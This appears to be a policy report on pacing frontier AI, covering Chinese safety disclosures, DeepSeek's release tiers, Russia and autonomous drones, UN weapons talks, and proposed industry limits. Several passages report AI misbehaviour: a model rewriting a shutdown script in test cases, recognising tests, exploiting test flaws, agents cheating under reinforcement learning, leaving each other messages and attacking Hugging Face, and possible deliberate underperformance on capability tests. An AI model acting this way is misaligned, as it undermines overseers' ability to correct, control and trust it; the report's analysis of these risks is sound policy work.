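A planned law could make some of this guidance binding. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that officials recently announced legislation on the full life cycle of AI. If it applied to training and internal use, it would fill the largest gap in the current rules. Three groups of legal scholars have written model AI laws, but the government doesn't have to adopt them, and an announcement gives little idea of what a final law will require. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American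 leaders will not take Chinese speeches about safety seriously until China has binding rules at least as strong as California's. That seems right, since China would give up more by passing such a law than by making speeches.

### What Chinese companies disclose

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They have published few safety results since then. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a SemiAnalysis review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to a particular model for 31 releases. Only nine of those had results at or before launch, and 813 of the 857 models had no safety disclosure at all.

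The 3.6% counts only published results, and companies may have run tests privately. It also gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship, and it covers a period that began before ChatGPT existed, when few companies anywhere published such results. We would need the same count for American companies to know how much worse China's record is. The figure of nine is still striking, because test results that arrive after a model's weights are public can't help anyone decide whether to release those weights.

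Several companies changed their practice in the autumn. Thorbecke lists the main cases:

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company |
| DeepSeek | Paid an outside organisation to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
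| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed |

Moonshot's change is the most relevant to the question of restraint, because customers presumably lose something they could have used. Alibaba's is harder to interpret, because a company that keeps its best model closed can also charge for it, so Alibaba might have done the same without any concern for safety. All five decisions concern what the companies test, disclose or release, whereas matching an American slowdown would require them to train more slowly.

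Research has grown too. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. A comparison of two months is weak evidence of a trend. Most of the research groups are also at universities, not at the companies that train the models.

### DeepSeek's rules for open weights

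On 3 December, DeepSeek went further and published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The business newspaper that published 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as accepting that frontier models may already have the potential to cause harm across society. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of them, DeepSeek compares a new model with other companies' models and assigns it to one of three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe the tiers:

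| Tier | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Its standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models that customers can use | The same approval, plus a documented margin of safety |

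DeepSeek also promises to test every model without its external filters before publishing the weights, since outside users will run it without them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may delay the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Because the tiers are relative, DeepSeek's duties depend on what its competitors do. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models and DeepSeek caught up with them, its next model would be in L3, the strictest tier. In that respect, an American slowdown would automatically make DeepSeek more cautious. But if another company published the weights of a very dangerous model, DeepSeek could use its standard procedure to publish anything slightly weaker. OpenAI's clause about rivals has the same weakness.

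The policy also leaves much to DeepSeek's discretion. ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own departments, and outside experts join only if DeepSeek invites them. 刘 doubts whether a company will keep promises it sets for itself when they conflict with its commercial interests, and Anthropic's promise to pause gives some reason for that doubt.

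### Do Chinese models resist control?

Chinese developers have a reason for caution whatever American developers do, because their own models misbehave in similar ways. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found, Thorbecke reports, that the basic components of a loss of control are already present and measurable. This is far from showing that any of the five could escape. A model might be able to copy a file to another computer, recognise a test and hide an intention, and still fail to combine these abilities into a working plan.

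Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period. But in 40% of the relevant test cases without external filters, and 12% with them, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down. It also tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

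The 40% figure is less certain than it looks. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised such tests as tests, so it might behave differently in a real shutdown. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, though it agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change or veto the findings. The testers could only send the model requests and read its answers, so they could learn little about how training produced the behaviour.

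Based on Concordia AI's findings, this model would fall into tier L1 in every area of DeepSeek's new policy, because stronger open-weight models already exist. The ethics committee would not have to approve its release, even though it sometimes resisted being switched off. DeepSeek says it will test models' tendencies as well as their capabilities, but the tiers depend on capability.

The newsletter Import AI describes an earlier study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached conclusions similar to those of Western researchers. This makes Chinese companies more likely to adopt precautions in their own interest. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down mostly after their own agents had attacked someone, and a Chinese company might do the same after a comparable incident.

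### Would Beijing want to slow down?

The Communist Party has an obvious interest in keeping AI under control. It has spent decades preventing any organisation from becoming powerful enough to challenge it, and it would not want a machine that ignored orders either. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh makes a similar case in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. He cites a September article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for "healthy and orderly" development and a comprehensive security barrier.

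Chinese officials' calls for AI safety can be ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A minister who uses it may be worried about rogue agents, foreign hackers or political dissent. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the authorities see closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as risks to national security. That fear gives China at least as much reason to catch up as to show restraint.

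It is unclear whether China's government would want a slowdown, but it could enforce one. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do this could also order a handful of AI companies to stop a training run, probably faster than an American president could.

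Economic growth is China's strongest motive for continuing to develop AI. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China is pursuing frontier AI while also deploying AI widely across the economy. Deployment would continue through a slowdown at the frontier, because factories can keep finding new uses for this year's models for a long time. China would therefore lose less from restraint than a country that cared only about having the best model. Military ambition is harder to reconcile with restraint. China's armed forces have planned openly for AI-driven warfare for years, and a general who expects a rival to have better systems has little reason to accept a pause that nobody can verify.

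*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has also publicly called some of the strongest warnings about AI "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. This is compatible with the concern in Framework 3.0, since a government can worry about losing control of AI and still suspect the motives of an American company that asks everyone to stop while it is ahead.

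American politicians usually describe China as the rival that makes racing necessary, while Chinese accounts describe the United States as racing and China as trying to catch up. Stanford HAI recounts that after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough hadn't happened in China, whose government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists export controls among the security risks of AI and accuses unnamed countries of using their technological monopoly to cut off the supply of chips and software.

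Both accounts have at least some basis, since American companies do have the lead and Chinese companies are trying hard to close it. A slowdown that froze both sides at present levels would therefore preserve America's advantage. In the stag hunt, hunters who cooperate get equal shares, but China would be agreeing to a smaller one. To accept that, it would need to believe either that the danger was very great or that it would get something in return.

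Export controls make this harder to resolve. They help maintain the lead that would let American developers slow down safely, but they also give Chinese officials good evidence that the United States wants to keep China behind. If American developers slowed down while the US government tightened the controls, Chinese officials could easily conclude that the developers were slowing down only because the controls were holding China back.

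## How do Russia and autonomous weapons bear on the question?

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has since fallen far behind the United States and China. It has almost no chance of building the most capable AI, however slowly American developers go. Russia matters more as a country at war. Its army gains from using weapons that choose their own targets, and its diplomats can block rules on such weapons.

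### Could Russia overtake a developer that slowed down?

The strongest Russian supercomputer on the public Top500 list belongs to the search company Yandex. It dates from 2021 and has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. Yandex's three machines on the list have about 3,800 chips in total, under 4% of the 100,000 newer and faster chips in the American training runs that CSIS described.

The list is incomplete, because companies don't have to report their machines and Russia has found ways around export controls. According to trade records, an Indian drug company shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, enough to hold nearly 9,000 AI chips. Even with those chips, Russia's total would be about an eighth of what one large American training run uses.

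Russia can't make up the difference itself. Its processor designers relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that supply. Russia's own factories work at about 90 nanometres, which was the industry's best around 2004, while China's SMIC has reached 7.

Russian models depend heavily on foreign work. In November 2025, the state-controlled bank Sber published the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, whose design closely followed one that DeepSeek had released 11 months earlier. Yandex started from Alibaba's Qwen when it trained YandexGPT 5 Pro. Both companies can make useful products for Russian speakers this way, but they will stay behind the foreign developers as long as they follow published designs.

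Russia could therefore overtake only a developer that stopped for years, and several American and Chinese companies would overtake it first.

Russia can use a frontier model without training one, however, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to hackers from Russian military intelligence. The malware sent requests to a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands the model wrote in reply. As long as Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, Russia will get them at the same time as everyone else.

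Russia could steal better AI than it has. If unsophisticated attackers can get into OpenAI and Anthropic, as Christiano says, a state intelligence service probably can too. Racing ahead doesn't protect a developer from theft, because a thief gets whatever the developer has built. So Russia is a better reason to spend money on security than to hurry.

### How much do drones decide for themselves?

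Russia and Ukraine use huge numbers of drones, but a person still chooses the target for most of them, so they aren't autonomous weapons in the sense that worries the UN. Russia's Geran-2, for example, can fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot, but normally to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link. Both armies also use drones that trail a long glass fibre, which carries the video and commands and can't be jammed. These drones are no more autonomous than the radio-controlled ones.

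With automatic final guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software tracks its shape and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. If the link fails, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. In 2025, the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

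Some systems automate more of the process. Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer that lets a few drones coordinate an attack. People choose the target, and the drones then decide among themselves which one attacks and when.

The best-documented example of a weapon that may choose its own targets is the V2U, a Russian drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said the drone could use AI to search for and select targets. It contained a small Chinese computer built around an Nvidia chip. Ukraine had captured the hardware and could show what was inside, but as Russia's enemy it has an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming. Even if the V2U can select targets, a person may do so on most of its missions.

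The evidence from 2026 is similar. According to activists cited in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases, but not widely. Since these activists want a ban, they have little reason to understate how far the weapons have spread. Outsiders will find it hard to tell if that changes, because a strike may leave the same damage whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

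### Why armies remove people, and what can go wrong

Bondar's estimate shows how strong the incentive is. An army needs about 667 drones for 100 successful attacks if 15% of attacks succeed, but only 133 if 75% do. An army that gave up autonomy while its enemy kept it would need five times as many drones for the same number of successful attacks, which is a much more immediate penalty than an AI company faces for slowing down.

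Final guidance achieves most of that gain while a person still chooses the target. Automating more saves personnel and time. A Ukrainian officer has said that three people could run a Swarmer mission that would otherwise need nine, which matters to an army short of soldiers. But a person supervising thirty drones would soon approve attacks without checking them, so commanders may give up human control without deciding to.

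Defence also creates pressure, because there may be no time for discussion when a missile is incoming. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether the classification was right.

How often an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians for military targets depends on where it operates as well as on its software. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. Among 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles near the front, it would classify 855 military vehicles and two civilian ones as military. In a town with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it would classify 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones as military. The same drone could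 pass a test at the front and then, in the town, attack civilian vehicles about half the time.

A mistake could also start or widen a war. An autonomous drone might misidentify a patrol boat, the other side's defences might fire back automatically, and the first side's system might treat this as a new attack. Commanders would then learn of the exchange only after people had died on both sides, when backing down would be harder. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the UN resolution of 2025 lists miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups among the dangers. Spread to non-state groups seems likely, since cheap commercial computers can run the targeting software.

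Accidental escalation could threaten humanity's survival if it involved nuclear weapons. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. A system without that judgment might have passed on the warning as genuine. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes a related fear among former military officials that false or corrupted data could mislead AI in nuclear command systems and cause a hasty launch. In 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution asking nuclear powers to keep people in ultimate control of these weapons. The United States and Russia both opposed it.

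### What Russia says and how it votes

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that no new treaty is needed. It also wants governments to discuss the subject only under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. An October 2025 UN transcript records Russia welcoming the work of the CCW's expert group. CCW members decide by consensus, so Russia can take part in good standing and still veto the result.

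In papers for those talks, Russia has defined autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. A drone that explodes on its target might not meet this definition, because it is itself ordnance.

The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | Russia | United States | China |
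|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Against | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | Against | For | Abstained |
| 2025 | Against | Against | Abstained |

Few countries have sided with Russia in opposing UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In the 2023 committee vote, the United Nations recorded 164 countries in favour and five against. In 2024, only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Its opponents rejected a very modest step, since the resolution only encouraged CCW members to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement.

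The American change is at least as important as Russia's consistency. The United States also switched its vote from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI. According to Klare, it said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. That objection would also apply to an international agreement on frontier AI.

China's abstentions are more ambiguous. China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts. An army could comply by building a recall function into its drones, even if nobody used it.

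Countries near Russia also hesitated. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained in 2024. Within about a year, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined it. This is evidence that restraint is hard to sustain next to a rival who doesn't share it. But well over 100 countries stayed in the mine treaty, and most of them have no such neighbour.

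### The talks of 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to begin negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. In early September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the agreement, the American and Russian representatives removed several safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which cites The Washington Post.

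CCW members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the countries never formally adopted an agenda and held the whole week's talks informally.

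A clear majority of countries wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. The majority first agreed to replace "protocol", which would have meant binding law, with "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still said that countries would "negotiate" and that the instrument would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without specifying what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

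Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, gives much the same account. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. A diplomat who took part told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remained possible.

The CCW has worked before. In 1995, its members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and Russia, China and the United States all eventually joined the ban. Armies gave up little because they had other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous drones are harder to ban because they are useful and neither side in Ukraine wants to give up an advantage during the war.

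Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could block it, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. It could still restrict what its members buy, build and export.

### How this danger differs from a misaligned agent

An autonomous drone may kill the wrong people, but it is unlikely to take over the world. It carries a limited load, can't copy itself and stops when its battery runs out. Its commander usually wants it to destroy things, so the main dangers are that it attacks the wrong target or is used by someone with terrible aims. A highly capable misaligned agent would be dangerous even if everyone involved had good intentions.

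Restraint on one of these dangers also does little to reduce the other. The V2U's small computer needs software that recognises vehicles, not a model that can do a week's research. If every frontier developer stopped work tomorrow, both armies could go on improving their drones. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. So Russia's refusal to give up autonomous weapons is a poor reason to reject a slowdown at the frontier. Frontier models can help armies in other ways, such as by analysing intelligence, but a developer can refuse a particular military use without slowing its research, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

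The two dangers could still combine. Marcus doubts that a superintelligent system would have any way to kill everyone, and at present such a system would need many people to fight for it. If armies came to rely on large fleets of autonomous weapons, an AI agent that broke into the weapons' control systems would need far fewer people. A dictator with such weapons would also depend less on soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

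## Can competitors agree to slow down, and could anyone check?

The pace of frontier AI depends mainly on a handful of American companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

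The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for one to begin, which made the statement easier to sign. Some of them would have to carry out a slowdown, including Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That matters if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each will be cautious only if it trusts the others to be. In that case, shared worry helps more when every company knows that the others are worried too.

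### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 12 September. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

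| Step | What it involves | Who is committed to it | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside examiners get lasting, employee-like access to each frontier developer | Anthropic, by its own choice | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will do the same |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord, and two have published data that could help them set a limit |
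| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and ways to verify them | Nobody | The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents |

Evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and would report incidents. An evaluator at OpenAI might have asked about the messages agents were leaving for one another in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

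Amodei's rivals quickly supported him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk of xAI and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed. Their support committed them to little, because none of them promised to slow down by any particular amount.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so no court can enforce it. Amodei called it only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

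Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a real weakness, because an evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation can publish a finding but can't stop a training run, and may soften the finding to keep the invitation. METR admitted to a similar worry when it investigated OpenAI.

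By November, Amodei wanted a law as well as promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but Congress has not enacted them.

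### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law could punish companies for agreeing to pause. The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. If all the makers of a product agreed to produce less of it, their customers would face higher prices. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree not to develop or release products.

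The legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Felstead discusses one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to stop. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court might condemn it without considering its purpose. Each company could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

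The features that would make an agreement work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence in an antitrust case that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a sufficient defence. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders. But a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

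*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss how fast to develop AI could easily discuss prices too. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one with conditions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they could explain which safety agreements they would accept. Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, because developers would then be obeying a law instead of agreeing among themselves to stop.

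Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for doing nothing than for avoiding a joint halt. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption or new legislation before it addressed safety, according to ABC News. Companies can publish measurements and invite evaluators without agreeing on anything with their competitors. A joint halt carries the greatest legal risk, and it is also what a developer that fears its rivals would most want.

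### Why the White House refused

Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is China. "Whoever wins with AI wins", he told reporters in Ireland the day after Amodei's essay appeared. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also thought winning would help address the risks. Winning might reduce the risk that China uses AI against the United States, but it wouldn't make an American system do what its developers intended, and haste could make that harder.

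Vice President JD Vance sounded less dismissive. When the companies signed the accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were frightened. In a post that Superville and Tang quote, he advised them to agree not to build superintelligence. He is right that a company needs nobody's permission to pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. But an agreement among the companies might break the law, and a company that paused alone would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

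Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an established company seeks rules that newer rivals will struggle to meet. Trump was suspicious of the same proposals for a reason that is hard to reconcile with this accusation, because he suggested the rules would ruin Anthropic rather than protect it. He asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

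How far Sacks is right depends on the rule. Audits and evaluators take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a big one's, so requiring them could protect Anthropic. A speed limit at the frontier would hurt the leaders, at least at first, because they would have to wait while others caught up. It could protect them later if it stopped a newcomer with a better method from overtaking them.

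*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei asking that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Still, Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Nobody should have to rely on his motives, since lawmakers can judge a rule by whom it restricts.

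The US government has shown that it can stop a company. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get round the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar reports that the White House had to use export control law because it had no law written for AI safety. The ban applied to finished models, but officials might find it harder to notice and stop a dangerous model still in training.

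### What would companies limit?

Companies would need a limit that they could all measure. Computing power is the obvious choice, because it depends on physical chips. They might agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

A cap on the computing power used for training weakens as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in what models can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would have allowed them. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each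 year, after two years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the cap began.

Capping developers' computing power would slow research to some extent, since they use it to test ideas. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 improvements used in two well-known models and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. About half of the improvements would have been possible with only eight advanced chips. The computing power needed for the more demanding improvements roughly doubled each year, so caps might slow future research more than they would have slowed past research.

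Pachocki suggests measuring what the computing power achieves. In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Developers measure its remaining error as

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where N is the number of tokens in a test passage and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The result, L, is the model's loss. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0. At a loss of 0.69, the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

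In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses on 22 November, although he knew they would help competitors judge its progress. He expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring agents by reading their written reasoning.

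Developers may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, what used to be a year's improvement takes about seven weeks. The acceleration could partly be a measurement error, because OpenAI used a small test set.

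Loss also fails to capture much of a model's capability, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow progress in that time. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's example that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 compared with 0.902) but scored lower on a capability index (137 compared with 149).

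Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's experience supports his concern, since its agents learned to cheat partly because reinforcement learning rewarded them for it.

Even two honest companies could disagree about who had reached the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second is in the range Pachocki worries about. Companies could solve this by dividing the total error by the number of letters instead. At present each company tests on its own private code, so they would also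 need to test on the same text and keep it out of training.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. These measures are more closely related to the danger than loss or chip counts are, but they are easier to manipulate. A company can change what it counts as research, and a model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly on it. For now, companies could treat a sudden fall in loss as an early warning that a model needs more testing, even if nobody knows exactly which capabilities will follow.

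### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CBS News says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

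A communication channel between governments could still prevent a disaster. Suppose agents escaped from a Chinese company's tests and attacked American hospitals, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. American officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by China and retaliate. A quick and believable explanation from Beijing could stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, and the Soviet Union went on to build thousands more nuclear weapons.

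Trump and Xi do not seem to have agreed on a limit to AI development either when they met in November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the following two weeks discussing how companies might set a limit themselves.

Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves. He argues that a country gives up little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

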